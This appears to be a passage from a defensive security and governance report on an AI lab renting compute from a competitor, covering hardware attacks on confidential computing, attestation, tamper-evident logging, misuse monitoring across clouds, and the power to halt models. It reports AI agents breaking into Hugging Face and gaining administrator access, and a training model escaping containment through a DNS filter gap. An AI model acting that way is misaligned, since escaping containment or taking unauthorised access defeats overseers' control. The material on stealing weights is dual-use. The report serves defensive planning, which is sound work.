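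Newer chips fix part of the problem. Intel (2026) describes a mode of TDX with cryptographic integrity, which should help to detect altered memory. This should help more against attacks like Battering RAM, which changed memory, than against TEE.fail, which obtained its keys by reading it. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their link to a suitable processor in hardware. Researchers have found three flaws in the standard for that link encryption, affecting some Xeon 6 and recent AMD chips, though SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* describes them as low in severity. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems use Nvidia's own processor, which none of the three 2025 studies tested.

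### Why the exclusion matters more to an AI lab

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for most cloud customers. A hospital that rents servers from Amazon mainly fears hackers, other tenants and perhaps a dishonest administrator. Amazon has little use for the hospital's patient records and would lose a great deal by stealing them, so the hospital can trust Amazon to guard the building.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, explains that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too. The design therefore guards against the software the company runs, but still relies on the company to keep the machine physically secure. This protects against an administrator acting alone, but the protection fails if the company itself is the attacker, and Anthropic's host at Colossus owns both the building and a competing AI developer.

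The closest precedents come from cryptocurrency, where some projects use confidential computing because they don't trust the people who run the machines. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, which helps assemble transactions on the Ethereum network and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected. An AI lab that adopts confidential computing to keep its weights from the host makes the same mistake about what the hardware protects against.

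The equipment would cost a host very little, and fits even the $1,000 budget of the amateur in RAND's lowest security level, SL1. But an amateur would lack the access and the skill. University specialists developed these attacks, though repeating a published attack takes much less expertise than inventing it.

The attacks also need people with different jobs. TEE.fail required opening the server and controlling its operating system, and AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as having both privileges and physical access. A technician can usually open a server but not log in as its administrator, while an administrator may work in another city. Confidential computing therefore makes theft much harder for either of them alone, but it protects far less against a manager who can assign both to the same job.

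### Scale, packaging and revocation

Even if an attack on one server in a laboratory doesn't scale to a data centre with tens of thousands, a host could steal a model's weights by compromising a single server, because every server that runs the model receives the same key or an equivalent one. Monthly inspections of a sample of servers would probably miss it. Suppose Colossus had 40,000 servers and Anthropic's staff opened 400 of them, chosen at random, each month. If SpaceX had fitted devices to 1,000 servers to read customers' conversations, the inspectors would almost certainly find at least one in the first month. If it had fitted a device to only one server to steal the weights, they would have a 1 percent chance of finding it that month.

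Memory inside the GPU package is much harder to reach than separate memory modules. The H100 has its memory and processor in one package (Nertney 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*), so a thief would have to open the package and probe tiny connections. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* describes such attacks as physically destructive and out of scope. This protects weights well once they are in the GPU, but the virtual machine first decrypts them using memory modules that plug into the motherboard. A typical decryption key is only 32 bytes long, and if it is easier to get, the thief doesn't need to capture a terabyte of weights from the GPU.

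Manufacturers can also revoke keys, and the lab would then refuse the chips that hold them. Revocation limits the damage only after someone discovers a theft, and though it could protect the lab's next model, it can't recover stolen weights. The Intel machine in TEE.fail still had a clean record when the researchers took its key. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers told Intel in April 2025, six months before Intel's public notice. A lab that checked every report during those months would have had no warning.

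These replies are good reasons to worry less about mass surveillance of users and repeated thefts, but they do little to reassure a lab that a host's managers couldn't steal the weights once.

### How an auditor should read an attestation report

Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* advertises attestation as cryptographic proof that hardware is "genuine and unmodified". An auditor should interpret this claim narrowly. A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip started the expected firmware and software with the right settings, but it does not measure what someone has attached to the motherboard. After TEE.fail, the auditor also has to consider whether the chip produced the report at all.

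| Threat | Effect of requiring a valid report | Further evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator reads memory through the hypervisor | Rules it out, except on chips with software flaws | Processor model and firmware version |
| Someone records data between processor and GPU | Rules it out if the report is genuine | Proof that the processor is an approved one |
| Someone records data between GPUs | Rules it out on Blackwell, but not on H100s or H200s | GPU model and mode |
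| Someone attaches a device to the processor's memory | Makes it costlier | Inspection of the server, then an unbroken seal |
| The host forges a report for a machine elsewhere | Makes it costlier, because the host must first extract a key | A list of approved processors and GPUs |
| Someone opens a GPU package and probes it | Makes it costlier and destroys hardware | An account of every missing or broken GPU |
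| The lab's own program leaks the weights | No effect | A review of the source code |

If Anthropic could show valid reports for all its servers at Colossus, on chips without known software flaws, an auditor could fairly conclude that the weights were well protected from SpaceX's administrators. The auditor would also need evidence about the building and the hardware, which no chip currently provides, to conclude that the weights were protected from SpaceX as a company.

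### Proof of location and of untouched hardware

Researchers have proposed ways to add a location to an attestation report. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a separate security chip on the server provides a second statement, signed by the cloud provider. The customer matches this statement with the processor's report to confirm that the virtual machine is running on the provider's hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has an organisation vouch for the machines it manages, and assumes that the attacker can't physically reach them.

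Both proposals would help a customer who trusts Google but fears an impostor. They don't solve Anthropic's problem at Colossus, where SpaceX would sign the statement and is also the company Anthropic needs protection from. SpaceX's signature would still be useful, because if SpaceX moved a server and kept vouching for it, Anthropic could show a court the signed false statement.

Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter approach, in which the customer lists individual processors known to be in secure places and sends secrets only to those. The lab could keep this list itself by adding each server's processor to its record of installed GPUs, and the key service would refuse any other combination of processor and GPUs. A key that SpaceX extracted from a server it bought elsewhere would then be useless. To get the weights, SpaceX would have to tamper with one of the listed servers, in a hall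 that Anthropic's staff can visit.

The remaining task is to show that nobody has opened those servers. An interposer may be invisible to the operating system, but a person who looks inside may well see it. Lab staff would have to check each server before sealing it. Fitting an interposer after that normally means switching the server off, and when the server restarts it has to request the key again. The lab could withhold the key until someone has checked the seal and, if it is broken, opened the server and looked at the memory.

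Inspecting restarted servers would take a moderate number of people. If 1 percent of 40,000 servers restarted each day and each needed a full 15-minute inspection, the work would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Intact seals would reduce this considerably. The 1 percent is a guess, and a bad week of power failures would leave many servers idle, waiting for inspection.

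The lab should also compare the key service's log with its own record of restarts. A key release without a matching restart could mean someone has used a forged report. However, the log would look normal if a thief had tampered with a listed server and waited for an ordinary restart. A quick inspection might also miss a device that the host had built into the motherboard before delivery. The lab could make such tampering harder by buying the servers directly from the manufacturer and having its own staff receive and seal them.

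## Keeping logs that are complete and private

Comparing key releases with restarts exposes a thief only if the record of restarts is accurate, and on rented hardware the host writes much of that record. So before a lab relies on a log, it has to know who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

### Use logs, administrator logs and site logs

Usage logs record what users and models did: the prompts, replies, tools a model operated and jobs that ran. Administrator logs record who logged in to manage the systems and which commands they gave. The lab and the host each keep their own administrator logs. Site logs record what happened to the machines and the building, such as door entries, restarts, firmware updates and replaced drives.

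| Log | Who can read it | Who can alter or withhold it | Commitments that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use log | The lab, and the host if the machine doesn't hide it | The lab, and host administrators on unprotected machines | Spotting misuse, spotting a model that exceeds its instructions, confirming a halt |
| Lab's administrator log | The lab | The lab | Keeping the weights from the lab's own staff |
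| Host's administrator log | The host | The host, and sometimes the administrators themselves | Keeping the weights from the host's staff |
| Site log | The host | The host | Keeping the weights secret, deleting them, preserving evidence |

The table applies when the lab rents machines and runs its own software on them. When a cloud company sells the lab's model through its own service, it may also write the use log.

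A lab can delete an embarrassing entry from its own use log without an outside auditor knowing. The techniques below work against a dishonest lab as well as a dishonest host, as long as someone other than the log's author holds the data needed to check it.

### Making records hard to falsify

The simplest way to protect any log, including the door log, is to copy each entry immediately to a machine the host doesn't control. The host can still cut the connection, so every machine should also send a short "still running" message each minute, and the lab should treat a missing message as an alarm.

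In a stricter design, the model stops answering if the remote machine doesn't confirm that it received the log. Anyone who wanted to use the lab's servers without being recorded would then have to change the lab's software. But a fault in the logging system would also take the model offline, so a lab would probably use this design only for its most dangerous models.

A host may refuse to send any of its log entries. SpaceX's door records at Colossus II presumably cover the people who work on Grok, and SpaceX has good reason not to give Anthropic a list of their movements. A hash chain partly solves this problem. A hash, like the measurements in an attestation report, is a short code calculated from a piece of data. In a chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. The host can send the lab the codes and keep the entries.

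Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. Each new code is the last three digits of the sum of the time written as a number, the rack number, and seven times the previous code.

| Entry | Time plus rack | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:10, technician opens rack 12 | 122 | 7 × 0 + 122 = 122 | 122 |
| 01:25, technician removes a drive from rack 12 | 137 | 7 × 122 + 137 = 991 | 991 |
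| 01:40, technician closes rack 12 | 152 | 7 × 991 + 152 = 7,089 | 089 |
| 02:05, technician opens rack 30 | 235 | 7 × 89 + 235 = 858 | 858 |

Suppose the host sends the lab the last code, 858, and a week later deletes the line about the drive. The codes for the three remaining lines are now 122, 006 and 277. When an auditor obtains the log and repeats the calculation, the last code is 277, which doesn't match the 858 that the lab received. The auditor learns that someone changed the log, but not what the missing line contained.

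The toy hash has only a thousand possible codes, so a forger could invent an extra event that brings the final code back to 858. SHA-256, a widely used real hash, has about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same code.

The chain doesn't protect the log until the host sends a code to someone outside. If SpaceX sent one code a day, it would have up to a day to rewrite the log first. The codes can also leak a little information, because a competitor could try every plausible time and badge number until one produced a matching code. To prevent this, the host should include a long random number in each entry before computing the code, and disclose that number only along with the entry.

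A hash chain exposes changes to a record, but it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Suppose the technician disconnects the rack's sensor before removing the drive, so the log never records the removal. The codes are again 122, 006 and 277, but this time the lab originally received 277, so everything matches even though the drive is gone.

Signing entries inside protected hardware has the same limit. A security chip or an enclave can sign each log entry with a key stored inside it and number the entries with a counter that only goes up. An administrator who takes over the log server then can't forge an entry, and a missing number indicates a missing entry. But the hardware signs whatever data it receives, including readings from a sensor that somebody has taped over. A host that extracted the signing key, as Chuang and colleagues did with an Intel processor, could sign any entry.

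### Checking the log against power and traffic

To find events that nobody recorded, a lab needs evidence from outside the log. Power use is one source, because working chips draw much more electricity than idle ones.

If a hall has 1,000 servers, each using 10 kilowatts when busy and 3 when idle, and the lab's use log shows 900 busy and 100 idle, the hall should draw 9,300 kilowatts. If the meter reads 10,000, somebody may be running unrecorded work on the machines logged as idle. But one secretly busy server would add only 7 kilowatts, less than a tenth of a percent, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variations in cooling and workload. Power readings can therefore help expose a large hidden job, such as a training run, but they are nearly useless for detecting theft of the weights, because copying a file uses hardly any extra power.

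Network traffic is better evidence of theft. A thousand servers producing text at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured would send about two terabytes a day. If the lab's router counted three, the extra terabyte could be a copy of the weights, even if the connection never exceeded its speed limit. The comparison isn't exact because formatting adds to the size of each reply, so the lab would have to learn how much traffic is normal. A thief who spread the copying over 100 days would add only 0.5 percent to each day's traffic.

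Both checks depend on who owns the instruments. An electricity reading supplied by the host is no more trustworthy than the host's log, so Anthropic would need its own meters on the cables that feed its racks and its own router on the network.

### Microsoft's email break-in and its lost logs

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China got into the Microsoft-hosted email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

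The State Department discovered the break-in before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alert relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought one. The US cybersecurity agency later concluded that the hackers couldn't have avoided leaving traces in that log, so other victims could have spotted them too if they had received and studied it.

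That last condition matters. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, because it was so large. Somebody investigated the alerts at the State Department even though the activity could have been normal and the same rule had raised false alarms before.

The Commerce Department had no premium licence, so Microsoft had not been collecting the fuller log for it. On 23 June, Microsoft told the department that the hackers had taken data two days earlier, and then switched on the fuller log, which could record only activity from that point on. Later records showed that the hackers had first got in on 6 June. British investigators also lacked the earlier entries and couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about that period. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum set of security logs by default, at no extra charge.

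These customers were using software that Microsoft ran, so they depended on their provider more than a lab that rents whole servers and writes its own use logs. But Anthropic depends on SpaceX for administrator and site logs, just as the Commerce Department depended on Microsoft. If SpaceX doesn't record logins to its management controllers today, an agreement signed next year can't recover those records.

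The loss in September 2024 was an accident. Microsoft told customers that "a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents" had disrupted log uploads between 2 and 19 September, according to a notice that Business Insider saw. The gaps affected Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, which many customers use to look for attacks. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had fixed the problem by undoing a change to the service and had notified all affected customers. Techzine gave a later date, 30 September, for the final fix.

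Customers were unlikely to notice the fault, because the services they used kept running normally. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft detected it on 5 September and began periodically restarting the failed software to resume log collection. Although Microsoft lost the logs by accident, a break-in during those weeks might have left no trace that the customer could see.

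Some of the techniques above would have helped here. The fault was in uploading, so customers could have seen the gaps if each machine had numbered its entries as it wrote them. A lab should expect more failures like this one than deliberate deletions. It should test for such failures by doing something harmless, such as deliberately failing a login, and checking that the entry arrives.

### What logs and bills reveal

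Complete logs are also attractive to thieves. A month of stored conversations may contain customers' source code, legal advice and medical questions, and a record of the lab's training jobs would help a competitor copy its methods. A running server's memory holds far less of this at any one time.

Customers have objected to the labs' logs for the same reason. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days, even for businesses that had arranged for it to keep nothing. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* adds that Anthropic would keep them for up to two years if its automated filters flagged a breach of its rules.

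A lab can store logs on the host's machines without letting the host read them by encrypting each entry with a public key and keeping the private key outside the data center. The lab should encrypt the entries inside an enclave, since an administrator could otherwise read them in memory before they are encrypted. It can also log the time, account and length of each request separately from its text, so that most of its staff never need to open the text.

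A cloud provider can see how much a tenant uses even when the tenant's data is encrypted. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that staff had investigated without opening the customer's files, looking only at Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. The records supported parts of the newspaper's report by showing how much storage Israel's defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the services based on this evidence.

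Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things Microsoft couldn't find out without breaking its privacy promises to customers. The amount of storage used was consistent with the allegation but couldn't prove what the files contained. Microsoft also began the review only after journalists had told it what to look for.

SpaceX could learn a good deal about Anthropic in the same way. Inference tends to rise and fall with users' waking hours, whereas a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them. Because SpaceX owns the power supply and the network, it could probably tell whether Anthropic was training a model at Colossus, roughly how large the run was and when it ended. That information would help the people planning the next version of Grok.

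Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might learn, among other things, how much computing power it needs, Forlini reported. The same reasoning applies equally to SpaceX. Anthropic has some protection because it built software that spreads its work across different companies' chips, so each host sees only its own share. But SpaceX's share may be about half by cost, which is enough to estimate the rest.

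Anthropic could disguise its activity by running pointless calculations whenever demand fell. At $3.1 billion a month, filling even 1 percent of the capacity this way would waste $31 million a month. It would be cheaper to have SpaceX agree to keep its billing and power data from anyone who works on Grok, although Anthropic would struggle to check that SpaceX did so.

### Who watches for misuse on a cloud company's service

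Many businesses buy Claude from a cloud company instead of from Anthropic. Amazon sells it through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry and Google through its Agent Platform. Whoever stores the prompts on these services is in the best position to notice misuse, such as a customer planning cyberattacks.

Storing prompts matters because a careful attacker splits a job into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so checking each request separately and then discarding it isn't enough. Detecting this kind of misuse requires keeping the requests for a while and comparing them.

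Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now keeps the logs for Anthropic's Fable models on Bedrock. When Fable 5 appeared in June, AWS told customers to choose a setting that let it share their prompts with Anthropic. It no longer tells them to, and AWS's *Data retention* describes the setting as a leftover. The same page states that AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days, may review them, and passes none of them to Anthropic. Anthropic can't look at them itself either, because developers have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

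The rules differ between models, even on the same service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the rule for most OpenAI models is narrower, and AWS keeps only the traffic that automated filters have flagged.

| Model and service | Who keeps prompts and replies | Who checks for misuse | Terms described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
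| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nobody, as a rule | AWS may run automatic checks on each request | AWS |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days, if flagged | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic handles the data | Anthropic | Microsoft and InfoQ |
| Models that Microsoft sells directly on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

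Microsoft describes Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data on Foundry, even when the machines are Microsoft's. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's safety staff can receive flagged conversations from Foundry. Microsoft uses its own systems and staff to look for harmful use of the models it sells directly, and some large customers can apply to change this.

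Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* applies a single 30-day rule to the Fable models on every service, including Google's, and refers to the stored data as held by Anthropic. That doesn't match AWS's terms. AWS's account is more detailed and probably right for Bedrock, but an auditor should get Google's terms from Google.

Anthropic depends on AWS to carry out one of its safety commitments on Bedrock. AWS has reason to do this well, since it doesn't want criminals on its service either. But it is also judging its own paying customers, and Anthropic can't read the conversations to check AWS's work. If AWS agreed, Anthropic could open test accounts, imitate a known pattern of misuse and measure how long AWS took to react.

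Anthropic may see more of how its models are used at Colossus than on Bedrock, even though Amazon's management is friendlier to it than SpaceX's. SpaceX supplies machines for Anthropic's own subscribers. Their requests pass through Anthropic's software, so Anthropic can write the use log itself.

Under a newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a company can keep the logs of its prompts in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. Warnings go to the company's security staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. By 23 November, Anthropic's business customers could keep the data on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

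Sending warnings to the customer should work well when a bank's employee misuses Claude or a thief steals the bank's password, because the bank wants to know. It works badly when the customer is the culprit, because the warning goes to the people misusing Claude. Anthropic limits this risk by deciding which customers are eligible, and it still runs filters that check every request as it arrives.

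Until 31 December 2026, eligible Bedrock customers can use the Fable models without having any prompts stored, according to AWS. This means nobody can compare those customers' prompts across sessions, which Anthropic considers necessary.

Splitting the logs among Anthropic, AWS and the customers also helps an attacker who spreads one job over several services, because each company sees only a few harmless-looking requests. AWS and Anthropic could reduce this weakness without sharing users' conversations by each sending a trusted third party scrambled versions of the payment details and network addresses behind suspicious accounts. The third party could then tell them when the same person appeared on both lists.

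## Keeping the power to stop a model, and not being cut off by the host

Noticing misuse, or a model acting outside its instructions, helps only if someone then stops the model. On rented hardware, both the lab and the host can do this. The lab's safety commitments sometimes require it to halt its own work. The host controls the electricity, so it can halt the lab's work even without the lab's agreement.

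### How a lab halts a model on rented machines

A lab can stop a model remotely in three ways. Its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, can end the job. Its key service can withhold the key that decrypts the weights. The lab can also block network traffic, so that users' requests no longer reach the model and the model can't reach the internet.

Withdrawing the key does not stop a server that has already loaded the weights. A lab can get around this by requiring each server to renew its permission every few minutes and to shut the model down if it gets no answer.

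| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Does the lab need the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Users' requests and the model's access to outside systems | The model, which keeps running | Only if the host runs the router |
| Ending the jobs | Training and replies | Saved copies on disk | No |
| Withdrawing the key | New starts and restarts | Running servers, unless their permission expires | No, if the lab runs the key service |
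| Cutting the power | Everything on those machines | Saved copies, and anything running elsewhere | Yes |

If a model is attacking an outside system, the lab should block the model's network traffic first, because that ends the harm even if some servers are slow to shut down.

All three remote methods work only if the lab still controls its administrator accounts. An intruder or a model with access to those accounts could restart jobs as fast as the lab ended them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. A lab that loses control of its accounts needs the host to freeze them, disconnect the racks or cut the power.

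The host needs to know that a shutdown request is genuine. Otherwise, someone who called SpaceX pretending to work for Anthropic could switch off Claude for millions of people. The two companies should agree in advance who can request an emergency shutdown, require two of those people to confirm it, and keep the codes on paper, where someone who hijacks an account can't get them. They should also rehearse the call, so that they find problems such as an outdated phone number before a real emergency.

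A lab also needs the host's help if somebody has copied the weights to another machine in the same building. That machine isn't listed in the lab's scheduler, but the host can search for it and unplug it. Once a copy has left the building, neither company can stop it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

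OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the software rewards it for success. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

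The next halt went less smoothly. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access contacted a public chatbot through a gap it had found in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

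OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until 1 October. During it, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

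OpenAI now has a central system that tracks every job on its research infrastructure in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so a lab evidently doesn't have to own the machines to stop a model quickly.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and must pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore keep working for an hour before the 35 seconds start. The 35-second figure covers OpenAI's research machines, and the company doesn't give one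 for the service its customers use.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is a sensible design for a dangerous model, because an attacker gains nothing by disabling the system. But on rented hardware it gives the host more power. If Anthropic ran a similar system from outside Colossus, SpaceX could stop every Claude model there by cutting one network connection.

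### What a pause costs

Anthropic's full rent to SpaceX is $3.1 billion a month, or about $102 million a day. If every machine stood idle for two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, Anthropic would waste about $1.4 billion. If they stood idle for 90 days, it would waste about $9.2 billion, more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A pause would rarely leave every machine idle, though. OpenAI stopped training and testing but kept serving its customers. In September it was so short of computing power that it froze new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A lab with unmet demand can use the machines freed by a training pause to serve customers, and so waste very little rent. Anthropic's work at Colossus seems to be mostly inference, so a pause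 in training might hardly affect those machines.

Stopping a model would be expensive if the fault were in the one customers are using. Anthropic would then have to replace it with an older, safer model or offer none. Stopping Claude everywhere would have cost about $184 million a day in sales in the third quarter, so losing customers would cost more than the wasted rent.

Pausing to keep the promise costs Anthropic more under a fixed rent than if it paid only for the machines it used, because it owes the rent even during a pause. Suppose the machines at Colossus earn $150 million a day, an invented figure, and cost $102 million a day to rent. If Anthropic paid by use, a pause would lose $150 million in sales but save $102 million in rent, for a net cost of $48 million a day. With a fixed rent, the pause would cost the full $150 million a day, roughly three times as much.

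It also limits how long a lab can sustain a pause. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and must pay much of it whether or not it uses the computing. But many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it has to increase its revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. It could probably survive a two-week pause. After six months, many of its customers would have moved to a rival that hadn't paused, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing.

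OpenAI has large computing bills too, and it paused anyway, which is good evidence that such bills don't rule out short pauses. But its products stayed on sale throughout, and it acted after embarrassing incidents. It also chose narrower pauses than its own policy might suggest. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached its Critical level of risk, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The promise is voluntary, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes. In August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. It held back many Astra jobs but let others continue if they met its new security rules. That may fit the wording of the promise, but it illustrates that financial pressure is most likely to affect how much a lab decides to stop, since a lab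 can stop little and still keep its promise to pause.

### When SpaceX can end the agreements

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' written notice once an initial non-cancellable period is over. In June, SpaceX told investors that this period was three months, so Anthropic could have lost the machines as early as November 2026. The companies have since moved the dates. According to Anthropic's October filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, the period now ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for another. SpaceX could therefore take back some of the machines in early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May.

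These dates also determine how much a long pause would cost Anthropic. Once both initial periods are over, it could give notice on the first day of a pause and owe SpaceX at most the $9.2 billion for 90 days, although it would then lose the machines. If it stopped work today, in early December 2026, it would have to wait for those periods to end before giving notice. At the full monthly rate, it would owe between $12 billion and $18 billion, depending on how the rent is divided between the agreements.

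SpaceX wanted the flexibility of a short lease. In a post on 28 May, Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A few days later, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended. SpaceX could also use the capacity for its own models.

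This weakens the argument that SpaceX wouldn't throw out Anthropic, which supplies a third of its revenue. SpaceX would lose little if it could quickly find another tenant to pay the same rent. Google may be interested. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's computing power. But Google can leave its deal on 90 days' notice from 2027, and few companies could take over a bill of $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX also now depends heavily on renting out computing power. Udinmwen reports that Musk has told SpaceX engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence, since Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent them.

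SpaceX has more to gain from threatening to end its agreements with Anthropic than from ending them. On a podcast in November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that if new data centres became harder to build, SpaceX could end the agreements and offer new ones at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his argument and Musk's reply that the clause could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if computing power became plentiful and cheap.

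Musk is right about that, but 90 days' notice would hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX. He estimates that SpaceX needs eight or nine months to bring a data centre into operation and that its competitors need about two and a half years. Anthropic couldn't build a replacement in three months, so it would have to find a data centre that already existed.

The same weakness could affect safety, because a lab that has to renegotiate with its host under a 90-day deadline is in a poor position to insist on cameras, sealed racks or access to the host's logs.

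### What Musk has said about taking the machines back

Musk has made several inconsistent public remarks about cutting Anthropic off. Only the notice period is known to be in a contract.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Known to be in a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| May | SpaceX can take the machines back if its tenant's AI harms humanity | No |
| June and October | Either side can give 90 days' notice after an initial period | Yes, according to both companies' filings |
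| July | Musk would not seriously hurt Anthropic by cutting off its service | No |
| 8 November | The exit clause works in both directions | Yes, this repeats the notice term |
| 12 November | SpaceX would gladly have the capacity back, but Musk expects the opposite | No |
| 23 November | Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts | No, this is a forecast |

The remark from May, which Willison recorded, matters most. Musk may have meant only the ordinary exit clause, which lets SpaceX leave for any reason. But the unpublished agreements could contain a separate right to act over harm. If they do, the non-cancellable periods may not protect Anthropic from it, because contracts commonly let a supplier act on a customer's misconduct at any time. Anthropic's board should know which is true, who decides what counts as harm, and whether Anthropic gets a chance to respond first.

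In July Musk praised Anthropic as the leader in AI and swore not to sabotage the company, Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to 中财网's *马斯克力赞Anthropic AI领先 承诺不中断巨额算力供应* (2026), he supported this promise by saying that Tesla had opened its patents in 2014 and later let rival carmakers use its chargers, and that SpaceX had not raised its prices or imposed unfair terms on companies with competing satellites.

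That record deserves some weight, particularly the satellites, since those customers were direct competitors who depended on SpaceX. But Musk didn't consider their products a possible danger to humanity. A less flattering example is from May, when, as Willison recounts, xAI gave developers who had built software on its older Grok models less than two weeks' notice that it was shutting several of those models down. The developers were small customers on standard terms, so the episode is only weak evidence of how SpaceX would treat a tenant that pays billions.

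Musk's later remarks add little, because a tenant can't plan around them. He made the one on 12 November in reply to reports that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026). Less than two weeks later he predicted that Anthropic would want far more, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

### How the large clouds suspend customers

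SpaceX's 90 days' notice is generous for the industry. Amazon's and Google's standard terms let them end a customer's agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, though a customer as large as Anthropic presumably negotiates better terms.

Suspension can come much faster than termination. Amazon's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately on notice if it decides that the customer has broken the agreement, creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to legal liability. Google generally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use rules, but can act at once to protect its systems or obey the law. Microsoft promises notice unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately, and it suspends only the services where suspension is necessary. Microsoft's terms would help a lab most, because the lab could lose one cluster and keep its other services.

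Four cases show how such powers work in practice, including one in which the host didn't mean to use them.

| Host and tenant | Notice | Cause | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
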